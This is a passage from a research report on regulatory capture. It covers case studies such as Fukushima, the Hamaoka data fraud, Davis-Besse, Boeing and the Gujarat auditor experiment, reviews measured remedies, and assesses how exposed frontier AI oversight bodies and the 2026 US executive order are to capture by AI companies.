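- about $50 million for other safety measures.

The penalty covered nearly 2,500 violations of safety rules. Peevey's successor, Michael Picker, admitted that the commission had "failed to keep vigilant", according to Courthouse News.

A federal jury convicted PG&E of six felonies in August 2016 and acquitted it on six other counts. Five convictions were for wilfully breaking pipeline safety law between 2007 and 2010, in part by failing to fix records PG&E knew were inaccurate or incomplete. The sixth was for obstructing the NTSB's investigation. PG&E had given investigators a policy on manufacturing defects, then tried to withdraw it by calling it an unapproved draft.

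The federal judge fined PG&E $3 million, the maximum, and ordered five years' probation, an outside monitor and 10,000 hours of community service, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *PG&E Ordered To Develop Compliance And Ethics Program*. The fine was about 0.2% of the penalty imposed by the state commission, which was supposedly friendly to PG&E. However, the commission imposed its penalty only after an explosion that made leniency politically difficult.

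### Fukushima and the charge of capture

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off the power needed to cool reactors at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, run by the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), and three of them melted down. Japan's parliament appointed a ten-member commission, which included two doctors, a seismologist, two lawyers and a journalist. It held 900 hours of hearings, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *A manmade accident*.

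The National Diet of Japan's *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* found that TEPCO and its regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, had both known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all the plant's electricity. The agency did not make TEPCO act on this. It also kept its concerns from the public, so nobody outside could press for better defences. It had accepted a method for estimating tsunami heights without checking it properly, although power companies had helped develop the method.

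In the early 1990s, Japan's Nuclear Safety Commission decided that plants did not need to prepare for a long loss of all power, on the grounds that this was unlikely and other protections existed. It then asked the power companies to write the justification. Later, the nuclear safety agency, a separate government body, did not pass on precautions that American regulators had ordered after the attacks of September 2001. The inquiry into the Fukushima accident thought those precautions might have prevented it.

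TEPCO, which ran the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, had reasons to resist stricter rules, which could interrupt the running of its plants and help opponents who were suing to close them. Japan's parliamentary inquiry into the 2011 accident, which it called "manmade", found that the company used the industry's trade federation to oppose new rules and prolong negotiations, and that the regulators gave way.

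This evidence meets much of Carpenter and Moss's test for capture. Protecting reactors from a danger that both sides recognised was clearly in the public interest, and the industry worked to postpone that protection. This would be corrosive capture. The blackout decision is the best example, because officials let companies write the reasons for exempting themselves.

The word "capture" is still open to two objections. First, the safety agency belonged to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which promoted nuclear power, so its officials may have been serving the government's energy policy more than TEPCO. In that case, Posner would look for the problem in the policy rather than the agency. Second, the inquiry traced the regulator's capture to its lack of expertise. An agency that cannot check a company's calculations may accept them without being pressured, which is closer to information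 capture.

A separate government-appointed committee, the Investigation Committee on the Accident at Fukushima Nuclear Power Stations, reported on 23 July 2012. Its *Executive Summary of the Final Report* (2012) examined the regulators, TEPCO's competence and Japan's failure to keep up with international standards. The committee called for a more independent regulator with better specialists. The two inquiries' remedies overlapped, so a government could act on both without deciding whether "capture" was the right word. Independence alone would not have been enough, since an independent agency without tsunami experts would still have had to trust TEPCO's figures.

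### The new Japanese regulator and Hamaoka

In 2012 Japan replaced the safety agency with the Nuclear Regulation Authority, which is outside the industry ministry and does not appear to favor the industry. The authority made companies show that their reactors met stricter rules before restarting them. Japan had 54 reactors before the accident, and only 15 had resumed operation by September 2026, according to World Nuclear News' *Chubu withdraws restart applications for Hamaoka units* (2026). The authority had been reviewing two reactors at the Hamaoka plant for more than a decade without approving a restart.

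The Hamaoka case shows that a strict regulator can still be deceived. Scientists expect a major earthquake in the plant's area, so its owner, Chubu Electric Power, had to estimate the strongest shaking the reactors might face. Chubu told the regulator that it had simulated 20 sets of seismic waves under different conditions and chosen the one closest to the average. Xinhua's *Investigation confirms data fraud by Japanese nuclear plant operator* (2026) describes how employees actually chose the wave they wanted first, then picked 19 others that made it look average.

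Suppose an honest set of simulations gives an average shaking of 1,000 units, but the company would prefer 800. It can run many more simulations, pick one that gives 800, and submit it with 19 others that average about 800. All 20 results come from genuine calculations, so a regulator could check every one and still miss the fraud. The regulator would need to see the discarded simulations or choose the conditions itself to catch it.

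A committee of outside lawyers reported in September 2026 that at least 208 of Chubu's 225 suspect assessments involved false explanations, concealment or other misconduct. It could not judge the other 17 because too few documents were available. The falsification had begun by about 2012, and employees felt pressure from senior managers over delays to the restart. Whistleblowers raised the problem internally in 2019 and 2021, but senior managers dismissed their concerns. Chubu admitted in January 2026 that it might have selected data in its own favour. After the committee's report, the company withdrew its applications, and its president and chairman resigned.

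Chubu submitted an improvement plan in November, according to Nippon.com's *Chubu Electric Submits Improvement Plan over Hamaoka Scandal* (2026). On 1 December Japanese media reported that the authority's staff had given the violation the most serious of four ratings, and that a penalty was likely before the end of the year. Zhang's Xinhua article *日本一核电站抗震数据造假被定为“最严重”级别* (2026) summarises these reports in Chinese.

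The authority's response so far is evidence against capture. But it failed for a long time to notice the fraud, which suggests information capture, because Japan had made its regulator more independent of the industry while still leaving it reliant on company data.

### The near miss at Davis-Besse

FirstEnergy, the company in the Ohio bribery case, also owned the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in that state. In 2001 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates American reactors, was worried about cracks in the tubes that pass through the reactor vessel's lid at plants of this kind. FirstEnergy wanted to postpone the shutdown needed for an inspection, and the NRC's staff let it wait about six weeks past the date they had first proposed.

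In March 2002, workers found that coolant leaking from the tubes had badly corroded the lid, an important barrier against a release of radiation. In one place only a thin steel lining remained. Nobody was hurt, but *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by GAO, the investigative office of the US Congress, called it the most serious safety issue at an American commercial reactor since the Three Mile Island accident of 1979.

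The NRC's inspector general reported in December 2002 that the staff had allowed the delay largely because they worried about what a shutdown would cost FirstEnergy. According to the trade magazine ENR, the NRC's commissioners unanimously accepted one of the inspector general's five findings in part and called the others "unjustified, unfair, and misleading". Meserve (2003), then the NRC's chairman, gave the commissioners' answer in *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse*, which describes the delay as slight.

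A regulator can consider a company's finances without being captured, because any regulator with the power to close a plant has to decide how much risk justifies the cost. A short delay could be reasonable if the danger were very small. But GAO found that the NRC had underestimated the risk, and that even its low estimate exceeded the level it normally accepted. The NRC also had no specific guidance for deciding when to shut a plant down. It used guidance written for changes to operating licences, did not always follow it, and kept poor records of how it had applied it.

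The corrosion had been developing for years, so the delay was also not its main cause. GAO blamed poor information and mistaken trust for the NRC's failure to find the corrosion. Inspectors had seen signs of leaks and corrosion but did not recognise their importance or pass the information on properly. The agency also considered FirstEnergy a good operator, so it inspected the plant less and asked fewer questions. The NRC complained that a draft of GAO's report was not balanced (NRC 2004).

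The inspectors' failure to recognise the signs suggests they lacked expertise, and the faulty risk estimate was an error. The best evidence for cultural capture is the staff's attention to FirstEnergy's costs and their high opinion of the company. Even so, a regulator with limited staff has good reason to inspect trusted companies less often, though with fewer inspections it may fail to discover that a company didn't deserve that trust.

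### Boeing and delegated certification

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorises some of Boeing's employees to check and approve the company's aircraft on the government's behalf. They know the aircraft well, and using them leaves government inspectors free for other work. But Boeing pays them and controls their careers, so they may hesitate to delay one of its projects.

Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in Indonesia in 2018 and Ethiopia in 2019, killed 346 people. In both, flight-control software responded to a faulty sensor by repeatedly pushing the plane's nose down. Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about this software. Delegating certification work to Boeing made the FAA more dependent on the company for information, but deceiving a regulator is different from capturing it. Congress had also permitted the delegation, so replacing the FAA's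 staff would not have removed the conflict of interest.

In 2020 Congress gave the FAA more control over the company employees who act for it and barred companies from interfering with their work. The FAA also took back the power to issue airworthiness certificates, which confirm that an individual aircraft is safe to fly. It did so for the 737 MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022, after problems with production quality, according to Ryan's *FAA Lets Boeing Certify 737 MAX, 787 Again*.

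In May 2025 the FAA renewed Boeing's general authorisation for three years. From 29 September that year, Boeing and the FAA took alternate weeks issuing certificates for some 737 MAX and 787 aircraft. The FAA (2025) said this would let its inspectors spend more time watching production. The FAA could also compare Boeing's work with its own, because both were certifying similar aircraft. In July 2026 the FAA (2026) restored Boeing's authority to certify all aircraft of both models, citing eight months of data that showed consistent production quality.

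Airways points out that these certificates cover individual new aircraft, not the approval of a design. The software that contributed to the crashes was a design fault, so checking each aircraft as it left the factory would not have prevented them. Boeing's good production record is therefore weak evidence on whether its employees should approve designs.

### The selection problem

These inquiries all followed accidents. Investigators looked for weaknesses in the regulator and found them, but they didn't check how often regulators had the same weaknesses where no accident had happened.

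Suppose that 60 of 100 safety regulators are short of staff, and that this has no effect on accidents. If ten of the 100 each oversee a company that has a major accident, about six of the ten inquiries will still find a staff shortage, and each of those may reasonably list it as a contributing cause. Nobody will investigate the other 54 or so understaffed regulators, because no accident happened under them. The same applies to friendly emails with companies, staff who used to work in the industry, or a habit of not issuing fines.

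Studying accidents can also miss captured regulators, because serious accidents are rare and a captured regulator may oversee an industry for decades before one happens. PG&E's defective pipe lasted 54 years before it burst. Shortly before the accident, the federal pipeline agency had been scoring the California regulator's safety programme in the mid to high 90s. The NTSB criticised both agencies for concentrating on records and plans instead of checking how well safety programmes worked. Routine reviews of every regulator would avoid the bias of studying regulators only after accidents, provided that the reviews tested whether safety programmes worked.

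Investigators also know the outcome, which makes inspectors' errors look more like negligence, or even favouritism, than they may have been. At Davis-Besse, signs of corrosion that seem obvious in hindsight were among many observations that inspectors had to interpret at the time.

California's gas companies had the same regulator but differed greatly in how well they maintained their pipelines, which is evidence against blaming the regulator alone. The state's oil and gas pipelines had different regulators with different powers to impose fines, so comparing their accident records could show whether stronger powers improved safety. The review panel suggested that the gas regulator might learn from the fire marshal, who regulated oil pipelines, but it did not fully compare the two.

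## What has been measured about capture and its remedies?

The strongest evidence for a remedy comes from an experiment in Gujarat, India, that stopped factories from choosing and paying their own pollution auditors and had other engineers recheck the auditors' readings. False reports of compliance fell by about 80%. Most other statistical studies compare American utility commissions. They suggest that electing commissioners, lengthening their terms and funding consumer advocates all help customers, though the measured gains are modest. Unlike accident inquiries, these studies include regulators under which nothing went wrong, but few measure safety.

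### The revolving door

In 1979 the political scientist William Gormley studied people who moved from broadcasting to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies* reports that these moves were associated with a greater likelihood of decisions that favoured broadcasters. In 1986 Cohen extended the analysis to include where commissioners went after they left.

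These findings are hard to interpret because a president who wants lighter regulation may appoint a former broadcaster for that reason, and might otherwise have found a lawyer or politician with the same opinions. The FCC also had only seven seats at the time, so a few individuals could strongly affect the results. A later study examined 7,530 speeches and statements by FCC commissioners from 1994 to 2017. According to the journalism website NewsLab, the researchers also checked which commissioners had worked for the industry before or after their time in office. This data could show whether commissioners with industry ties describe problems differently, as we would expect under cultural capture, but not whether they vote differently.

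The hope of an industry job could also make an official tougher. A company that wants help with regulation needs someone who understands it, so an ambitious official has a reason to learn the industry thoroughly and show skill in difficult cases. If so, banning later industry jobs would remove a reason to do good work as well as a reason to be lenient.

*Behind the Revolving Door* (Salant, 1995) offers another defence. In its model, a company has little reason to invest if its managers and regulators all leave at once, because neither side will remain to reward the other for cooperating. Staggered terms and the prospect of moving between the two sides can make the relationship last longer, and so improve the company's performance. But a lasting relationship could also help the two sides exchange favours at the public's expense.

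Many governments impose a cooling-off period, during which former officials may not lobby their old agency or take certain jobs. Bils and Judd modelled the careers of officials who become lobbyists, whose value depends on their connections in government and fades as those contacts leave too. A cooling-off period should therefore make a departing official less valuable as a lobbyist, but it also changes when other officials leave, which affects how long everyone's connections last. This makes its total effect on lobbying hard to predict from one person's incentives. The model does not measure whether regulators become stricter.

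### Officials who avoid complaints

In 1972 the economist George Hilton suggested that regulators pacify companies in the hope of a job, and called this "minimal squawk" behaviour. In *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior*, Leaver (2009) argued that a public-spirited official who expects nothing from the industry might do the same to avoid criticism.

In Leaver's model, a power company's costs have either fallen or risen, and the commission should open a review to cut the company's rates only if costs have fallen. The company knows its costs. The commissioner has only evidence that is usually right, though more capable commissioners have better evidence. The company threatens to publicise the mistake if the commission opens a review when costs have risen, but stays quiet if the commission fails to open one when costs have fallen.

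Able commissioners benefit from opening reviews, because their reviews usually prove justified and show their skill. Less able commissioners can hide their mistakes by leaving the company alone. But if they never opened a review, outsiders would take any review as a sign of ability, and less able commissioners would be tempted to open one. On balance, the commission opens too few reviews, and the company benefits without bribing or hiring anyone.

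Leaver used the length of commissioners' terms to distinguish this behaviour from capture. If commissioners trade favours with companies, a longer term gives the two sides more time to build trust, so it should lead to fewer reviews. If commissioners mainly fear for their reputations, a longer term postpones the day when they need a new job, so it should lead to more. The model gives the weight of reputation, relative to the satisfaction of making good decisions, as

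weight = 1 / ((1 + i)^(T + 1) − 1)

where T is the length of the term in years and i is the rate at which the commissioner discounts the future. At a rate of 5%, the weight is about 3.6 for a four-year term and 2.5 for a six-year term, so the longer term reduces it by about a third.

Leaver's 2007 working paper tested the two predictions on 99 electricity companies in 39 states from 1982 to 1990. Lengthening regulators' terms from five years to six raised a company's chance of facing a review in a given year by about 6 percentage points, and the effect was generally stronger when operating costs were falling. Five states changed their terms, and the average term in those states fell from 6.6 years to 4.8. The share of companies facing a new review fell from 63.6% to 4.6% in those states, and from 57.1% to 24.5% in states that kept long terms. The fall was 26 points larger in the states that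 changed their terms, which supports Leaver's explanation, but the result rests on five states and is only weakly significant.

The records also don't consistently show who asked for each review. A company whose costs are rising may request one to raise its prices, so a review isn't necessarily a sign of a tough commission. Leaver adjusted for factors that might lead companies to file, then checked prices directly. Each extra year in commissioners' terms was associated with household prices about 0.067 cents per kilowatt-hour lower. The working paper estimates a saving of around $20 per household a year, but this assumes that a household used about 30,800 kilowatt-hours a year, roughly three times the typical American household's use. At 10,000 kilowatt-hours, the saving would be about $7.

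The data reject only the version of capture in which longer terms make it easier, although Leaver concluded that they reject capture in general. FirstEnergy paid Samuel Randazzo before he joined the Ohio commission, so the length of his term would have made no difference to that payment. Leaver's work is more useful as a warning that short terms and bans on later jobs, two common proposals against capture, could make honest officials more timid.

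### Political spending and nuclear inspections

A company can also intimidate a regulator through politicians. *Flexing Muscle* (Gordon and Hafer, 2005) argues that political spending shows an agency how hard a company would fight an unwelcome decision. The agency may then decide that close inspection is not worth the trouble, even if nobody has asked it for a favour.

Gordon and Hafer compared the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's inspections of 63 privately operated plants with political spending by the plants' parent companies. They found strong evidence that large donors complied less with the rules than small donors but received less monitoring. They found weaker support for another prediction of their model, that companies cut political spending when they have problems the public can see.

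Better-run plants would justify fewer inspections, but they are unlikely to explain why large donors were generally inspected less, because Gordon and Hafer found lower compliance among those donors. In the case of Davis-Besse, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission did inspect less because it considered FirstEnergy a good operator. Of the statistical studies, Gordon and Hafer's comes closest to measuring capture of a safety regulator.

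Still, political spending was not assigned at random, so companies that spend heavily may differ in other ways, such as their size or the age of their plants. Breaking a rule is also not the same as having an accident. And an agency may be lenient because of wider politics, as Gordon and Hafer (2014) argued in their study of coal mines, *Conditional Forbearance as an Alternative to Capture*.

Weak inspection can also result from how an agency assigns its staff. *Regulation, Compliance, and Proximity* (Amore, Le Coq and Schwenen, 2025) found that American nuclear plants far from the regulator's regional offices tended to get less experienced inspectors. Doubling an inspector's experience was associated with plant staff scoring 0.3 percentage points higher in emergency training. This is a small change, but Amore and colleagues estimate that it would save the industry about $1.2 billion a year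 in lost revenue. An outsider who saw weak inspections at a remote plant might suspect capture when the cause was that inspectors did not want to work there.

### Electing the commissioners

In *Elected Versus Appointed Regulators* (2003), Besley and Coate explain why elected regulators might favour consumers. A governor who appoints commissioners is also responsible for schools, taxes and crime. Few people choose a governor because of electricity rates, so the governor can please the power companies without losing many votes. When voters elect commissioners separately, regulation is the main issue, and parties have a reason to nominate candidates who side with consumers. This addresses Stigler's objection that voters cannot vote on one policy at a time.

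Besley and Coate tested the argument by comparing average electricity prices for homes, shops and factories in 40 states that had not changed how they chose commissioners. They concluded that states with elected commissioners had policies more favourable to consumers. Because none of these states switched methods, they could not compare prices in the same state before and after a reform. States that elect their commissioners may also have had cheaper fuel or a stronger tradition of opposing big business, and statistical adjustments cannot remove every such difference.

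Besley also summarises evidence from other industries. In 1985 telephone rates were lower in states that elected their utility commissioners. The market value of life insurers that did business in California fell sharply after voters passed Proposition 103, which made the state's insurance commissioner an elected official. But the same measure ordered cuts in car insurance prices, which may have contributed to the fall.

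Lower prices are not always in the public interest. If an elected commission holds rates too low, a company may put off maintenance or new plants, and a commissioner who campaigned on cheap electricity has little reason to approve higher bills for safety work. Elections do not guarantee honesty either. California's voters elected the railroad commissioners who did favours for the Southern Pacific in the 1880s. Besley and Coate's argument depends on voters noticing what commissioners do, and those voters could not easily see it.

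### Consumer advocates

Many states fund an office to argue for customers before the utility commission. In *The impact of consumer advocates on regulatory policy*, Fremeth, Holburn and Spiller (2013) studied reviews of electricity rates from 1980 to 2007. They estimated that commissions in states with an advocate allowed companies a return on shareholders' money 0.45 percentage points lower than commissions elsewhere did. On $1 billion of shareholders' money, that is $4.5 million a year. Fremeth and colleagues put the reduction in operating income for the average company in the study at $7.9 million, or 3.7%.

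Companies also faced fewer reviews in states with advocates, perhaps because they avoided asking for increases that an advocate would contest and brought only their strongest cases. If so, the figure of 0.45 points understates what advocates achieve, because a commission would normally have allowed higher returns in those stronger cases. Leaver could still be right to treat more reviews as a sign of toughness, because a review that a commission opens to cut prices is very different from one that a company requests to raise them.

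Household rates were also lower relative to other customers' rates, so part of the benefit to households may have come from businesses rather than from the power company's profits.

Legislatures don't create advocates at random either. Holburn and Vanden Bergh (2006) studied why states had created them since the 1970s, looking at interest groups and politicians' positions. A legislature that sets up an advocate may also want stricter regulation in general. Fremeth and colleagues adjusted for lasting differences between states, but this adjustment cannot fully account for a change in political mood that led to both the advocate and the lower returns.

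Companies can respond to an advocate by turning to politicians. *Corporate Political Strategy in Contested Regulatory Environments* reports that from 1999 to 2010 American electricity companies gave more money to state politicians when they faced more opposition in commission hearings. The increase was larger when commissioners were inexperienced or close to reappointment. *Power Play* (2023) describes such contributions as implicit bribes, because politicians have significant control over the agencies. An advocate can therefore win the argument in a hearing but lose influence over who sits on the commission. An office that exists to keep bills low is also unlikely to push for expensive safety work.

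### The Gujarat experiment

In all of these comparisons, politics or a company's own choices decided where each condition applied, which weakens the evidence. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) avoided this problem in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* by working with Gujarat's pollution regulator to assign a reform at random.

Since 1996 the state had required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. Each factory hired and paid a private auditor, who visited three times a year to measure air and water pollution. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could serve the same factory for no more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for false reports. But factories paid an average of about $480 for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant cost around $800, so many auditors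 were evidently not taking all the measurements.

The experiment covered 473 factories around two cities, Ahmedabad and Surat, in 2009 and 2010. About half continued under the old system. For the other half, Duflo and colleagues made four changes:

1. They assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept that auditor.
2. They paid auditors from a central fund, at a fixed fee of about $900. The fee covered the cost of doing the work and did not depend on the result.
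3. Engineers from independent colleges returned unannounced to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew this could happen but not where.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half earned about $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700.

The changes supported one another. If factories still chose their auditors, those known to be lenient would keep getting work, even with occasional rechecks. If nobody rechecked the readings, an auditor could take the higher fee and still invent the numbers. And if the fee did not cover the cost of sampling, even an honest auditor would struggle to do the job.

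Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of factories under the old system, without warning the auditors. Overall, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a factory within the legal limit. For airborne particles, auditors reported 93% of factories as compliant, including 73% just below the limit (75% to 100% of it). The repeat readings put only 19% in that range and 59% above the limit.

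The auditors were making up results that would not attract attention. Their results clustered just under the limit, but the repeat readings did not. A cluster there can have an innocent cause, such as factories cleaning up only as much as the law demands. Capture could also produce one, if an industry had persuaded the regulator to set a limit that its factories could barely meet. In either case, the repeat readings would have clustered in the same place.

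Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as compliant. Better auditors joining the scheme cannot explain the improvement, because auditing firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution where the new rules applied. But the improvement was incomplete, since auditors under the new system still reported 39% of particle readings as just below the limit, compared with 14% in the repeat readings.

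Factories under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. Nearly all of the measurable reduction was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest factories. The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. The regulator's penalties help to explain this, because honest reports exposed the worst polluters to serious punishment, but moderate offenders could still expect a letter. The regulator threatened closure or cut off a factory's electricity in fewer than 10% of cases where pollution was less than 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% where it was over ten times the limit.

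The pollution estimate is less certain than the result on false reporting. A few extremely dirty factories under the old system account for part of the estimate, and capping the highest 1% of readings lowers it to 0.11. Duflo and colleagues thought the extreme readings were probably genuine, because those factories had bad records. They tentatively valued the benefits at $7,300 per factory and the costs at $1,300.

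The experiment tested the four changes together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Reported pollution rose sharply when accuracy began to affect pay, which suggests that the bonus helped, but this comparison was over time and not randomized. The experiment lasted only two years, and the colleges might have begun to collude with the auditors if it had run longer. Researchers raised the central fund themselves, so the experiment did not test whether a government could collect the money from industry without giving industry a say in how to spend it.

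The study also did not show that the pollution regulator was captured. The auditors had the conflict of interest, and the regulator had considered their reports useless for enforcement. The remedy addressed information capture by giving better facts to a regulator that was willing to punish factories. It would do much less for an agency that did not want to act. Its methods also depend on a second team being able to repeat the measurement. An engineer can take another water sample, but two honest experts may disagree about whether a reactor design is safe, and assessors of AI models will face the same problem.

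### The remedies compared

Only the Gujarat result comes from a randomised experiment. The other measured effects are associations and may partly reflect differences between the states or plants.

| Remedy | Evidence | Size of effect | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assign auditors at random, pay them centrally and recheck their work | Duflo and colleagues, 473 factories | False compliance down about 80%; pollution down 0.21 standard deviations | Safety (pollution) |
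| Use more experienced inspectors | Amore and colleagues, US nuclear plants | Training scores up 0.3 percentage points when experience doubles | Safety (training) |
| Fund a consumer advocate | Fremeth and colleagues, US rate reviews, 1980–2007 | Allowed return down 0.45 percentage points | Price |
| Lengthen commissioners' terms | Leaver, 99 companies in 39 states | About 0.067 cents less per kilowatt-hour for each extra year | Price |
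| Elect commissioners | Besley and Coate, 40 states | Policies more favourable to consumers | Price |
| Impose a cooling-off period | Bils and Judd, theory only | Not measured | Neither |

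## How exposed is frontier AI oversight to capture?

The bodies that oversee frontier AI are highly exposed to information capture, because they depend on the companies they oversee for access to models and much of their technical knowledge. But nobody has shown that AI companies control an overseer the way FirstEnergy influenced the chairman of Ohio's utility commission. The United States also has a problem that the older cases barely raise, which is that its government has restricted some companies' models under rules it has not published, and officials could use that power to favour or coerce a company.

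### Who oversees frontier AI?

In November 2023, the United Kingdom set up a government institute to test advanced AI, and in 2025 renamed it the AI Security Institute. Companies give the institute access to their models voluntarily, and it cannot stop them from releasing a product.

The American counterpart, part of the Commerce Department, also dates from November 2023. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, according to Mitchell's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026). It recently became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It too tests models by agreement, and in May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to the participating companies, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

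In April the administration chose a former Anthropic researcher as director of CAISI, then reversed the appointment within days. The next director resigned after a few months. In June, officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on the models it reviewed, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) puts CAISI's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's. Two former officials also said that the government had recently asked CAISI to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could mute CAISI's findings to please the industry, while others think the move could bring it more influence and money.

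The European Union has stronger legal powers. Its AI Act places duties on companies that make the most capable general-purpose models. The European Commission's AI Office enforces these duties, and violations can lead to fines. But the office relies on companies to report their own serious incidents. OpenAI did not report a serious incident in May 2026 involving RubyGems, a software distribution service. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* suggests this may be partly because the scope of the reporting duty is legally uncertain.

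Congress has not passed a general law on frontier AI, but California, New York and Illinois have passed their own. California's 2025 law requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans, report critical incidents to the state and protect employees who raise concerns. New York's law gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Neither state requires a company to get permission before releasing a model.

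### The executive order of June 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. The White House prepared an executive order in response and invited AI executives to watch the president sign it in late May, but abruptly postponed the event (Lennett 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). President Trump signed a nearly identical order on 2 June.

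The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* sets out a voluntary procedure:

1. Security agencies develop a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building qualifies.
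3. The developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to other "trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government together choose the partners that receive early access.

The order also specifies that this part does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval of new models. The May draft allowed the government up to 90 days of access, and some industry officials pushed for 14, according to a note by the lobbying firm BGR, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

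Despite the disclaimer, the order gives the government part of what a licensing regime would need. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* welcomes the government test as a firmer basis for reviewing models than President Biden's 2023 order. CEI's *Trump EO on AI recognizes innovation imperative but leaves room for overreach* supports rejecting formal licensing but warns about the government's growing role in choosing trusted partners.

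### Why Dean Ball calls it licensing

On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Mythos and to Fable, its publicly available version. Brennan Center (2026) describes the measure as a ban on foreigners using Fable, but its effect was to end public access altogether. (Anthropic released a newer version, Claude Fable 5.2, in November.)

On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, saying the government had asked it to. In July the administration cleared the model for a broad launch, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

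Dean Ball was the main staff author of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan (Mounk, *Dean Ball on Who Should Control AI*). In the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), he argues that the supposedly voluntary programme had become an involuntary system of approval before release, and that a company that ignored a request to delay could expect the treatment Anthropic had received. His main complaint is that nobody, including the administration, knows what a company must do to get approval.

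Ball's description fits what happened to both companies, although OpenAI formally agreed to the delay. The government finished its framework for testing models in August but had not released it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It was still secret in mid-October, when Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders could not tell which models it covered.

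Secrecy creates problems for companies and also makes capture harder to detect. Under the published test that replaced AT&T's protective devices, anyone could object if the Federal Communications Commission treated one firm differently. Nobody outside the government and the companies can check whether AI models approved under the June framework were treated alike.

### How AI differs from the older industries

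The Center for American Progress identifies OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as the clear American leaders. Three companies can easily coordinate their lobbying, and each has a great deal at stake in any rule. These conditions fit well with Stigler's argument about concentrated gains.

**Secret technical knowledge.** An AI model's dangerous abilities are harder to inspect than a railroad coupler, because they may appear only in particular tests. An AI company could run many safety tests and report only the most reassuring results, as Chubu did with its earthquake simulations for Hamaoka. A government with full access to the model can repeat the tests, which is a better check than Japan's regulator had, but it still needs people who know what to look for.

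**Overseers depend on the labs for access and staff.** British and American testers get access largely by agreement, so a lab that dislikes their conclusions may cooperate less next time. Many people with the right expertise have worked for the leading labs. For example, a former Anthropic researcher was briefly the choice to run CAISI. Excluding all such people would leave the overseer less able to check the labs' work.

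The difference in resources is also large. If a new model would earn its developer $300 million a month, a finding that delayed its release by 30 days would cost the company about 30 times CAISI's annual budget. In Laffont and Tirole's model, stakes that large make even inefficient favours worth offering.

The railroads' 1958 brake rules became hard to update over decades, but AI rules could become outdated within months. An overseer that must keep rewriting its tests will often have to ask the labs what to test for. On the other hand, the railroads' close relationship with the Interstate Commerce Commission took decades to develop. CAISI has changed its name twice and had several leaders in less than two years, so political upheaval is a more immediate threat to its independence than a similar relationship with the labs.

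Unlike an electricity company, an AI company has no exclusive territory, and no commission sets its prices or profits. The evidence about rate cases therefore applies poorly to AI companies, and the evidence about inspections and delegated testing is more relevant. AI companies can also threaten to withhold a service from a country whose rules they dislike, which a pipeline company cannot do.

**Rivalry.** Competing labs have some reason to expose each other's failings. Amazon raised concerns about Anthropic's safety with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). Such warnings can give officials information that the other company would not volunteer, but they can also be meant to hurt a competitor. Amazon's motive is especially hard to judge because it develops its own models but is also a major investor in Anthropic. Rivalry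 does less to prevent rules that are too weak, because every lab saves money when a safety requirement is removed.

AI gets far more public attention than the oil quotas Stigler wrote about. In one British survey, 72% of respondents said they would need stronger regulation to feel comfortable with AI. But attention may fade after an incident, as it does in mine safety. People also cannot respond to test results that CAISI does not publish.

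AI companies have less to gain from control over prices than the older industries did, but their overseers depend on them more for facts. Information capture is therefore a greater concern than the cartel-like regulation Stigler described.

### What studies of AI lobbying have found

The first substantial study, *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, dates from 2024, before the state laws and the June order. Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews with congressional staff, academics, think-tank staff and other policy experts. They did not invite anyone then working for a company developing general-purpose AI.

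Most interviewees did not think that industry had captured American AI policy. The majority worried that capture would lead to weak rules or none, rather than to rules that shut out competitors. In 15 of the 17 interviews, experts said that industry influences policy through agenda-setting, which means shaping which problems officials consider. Thirteen mentioned direct advocacy, and ten influence through academic research. Seven thought officials deferred to the industry because of its status, which is one of Kwak's mechanisms of cultural capture.

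These answers are informed opinions about a process that is mostly private. The interviewer also showed the experts a list of possible channels before asking which ones mattered, so they may have named some they would not have thought of themselves.

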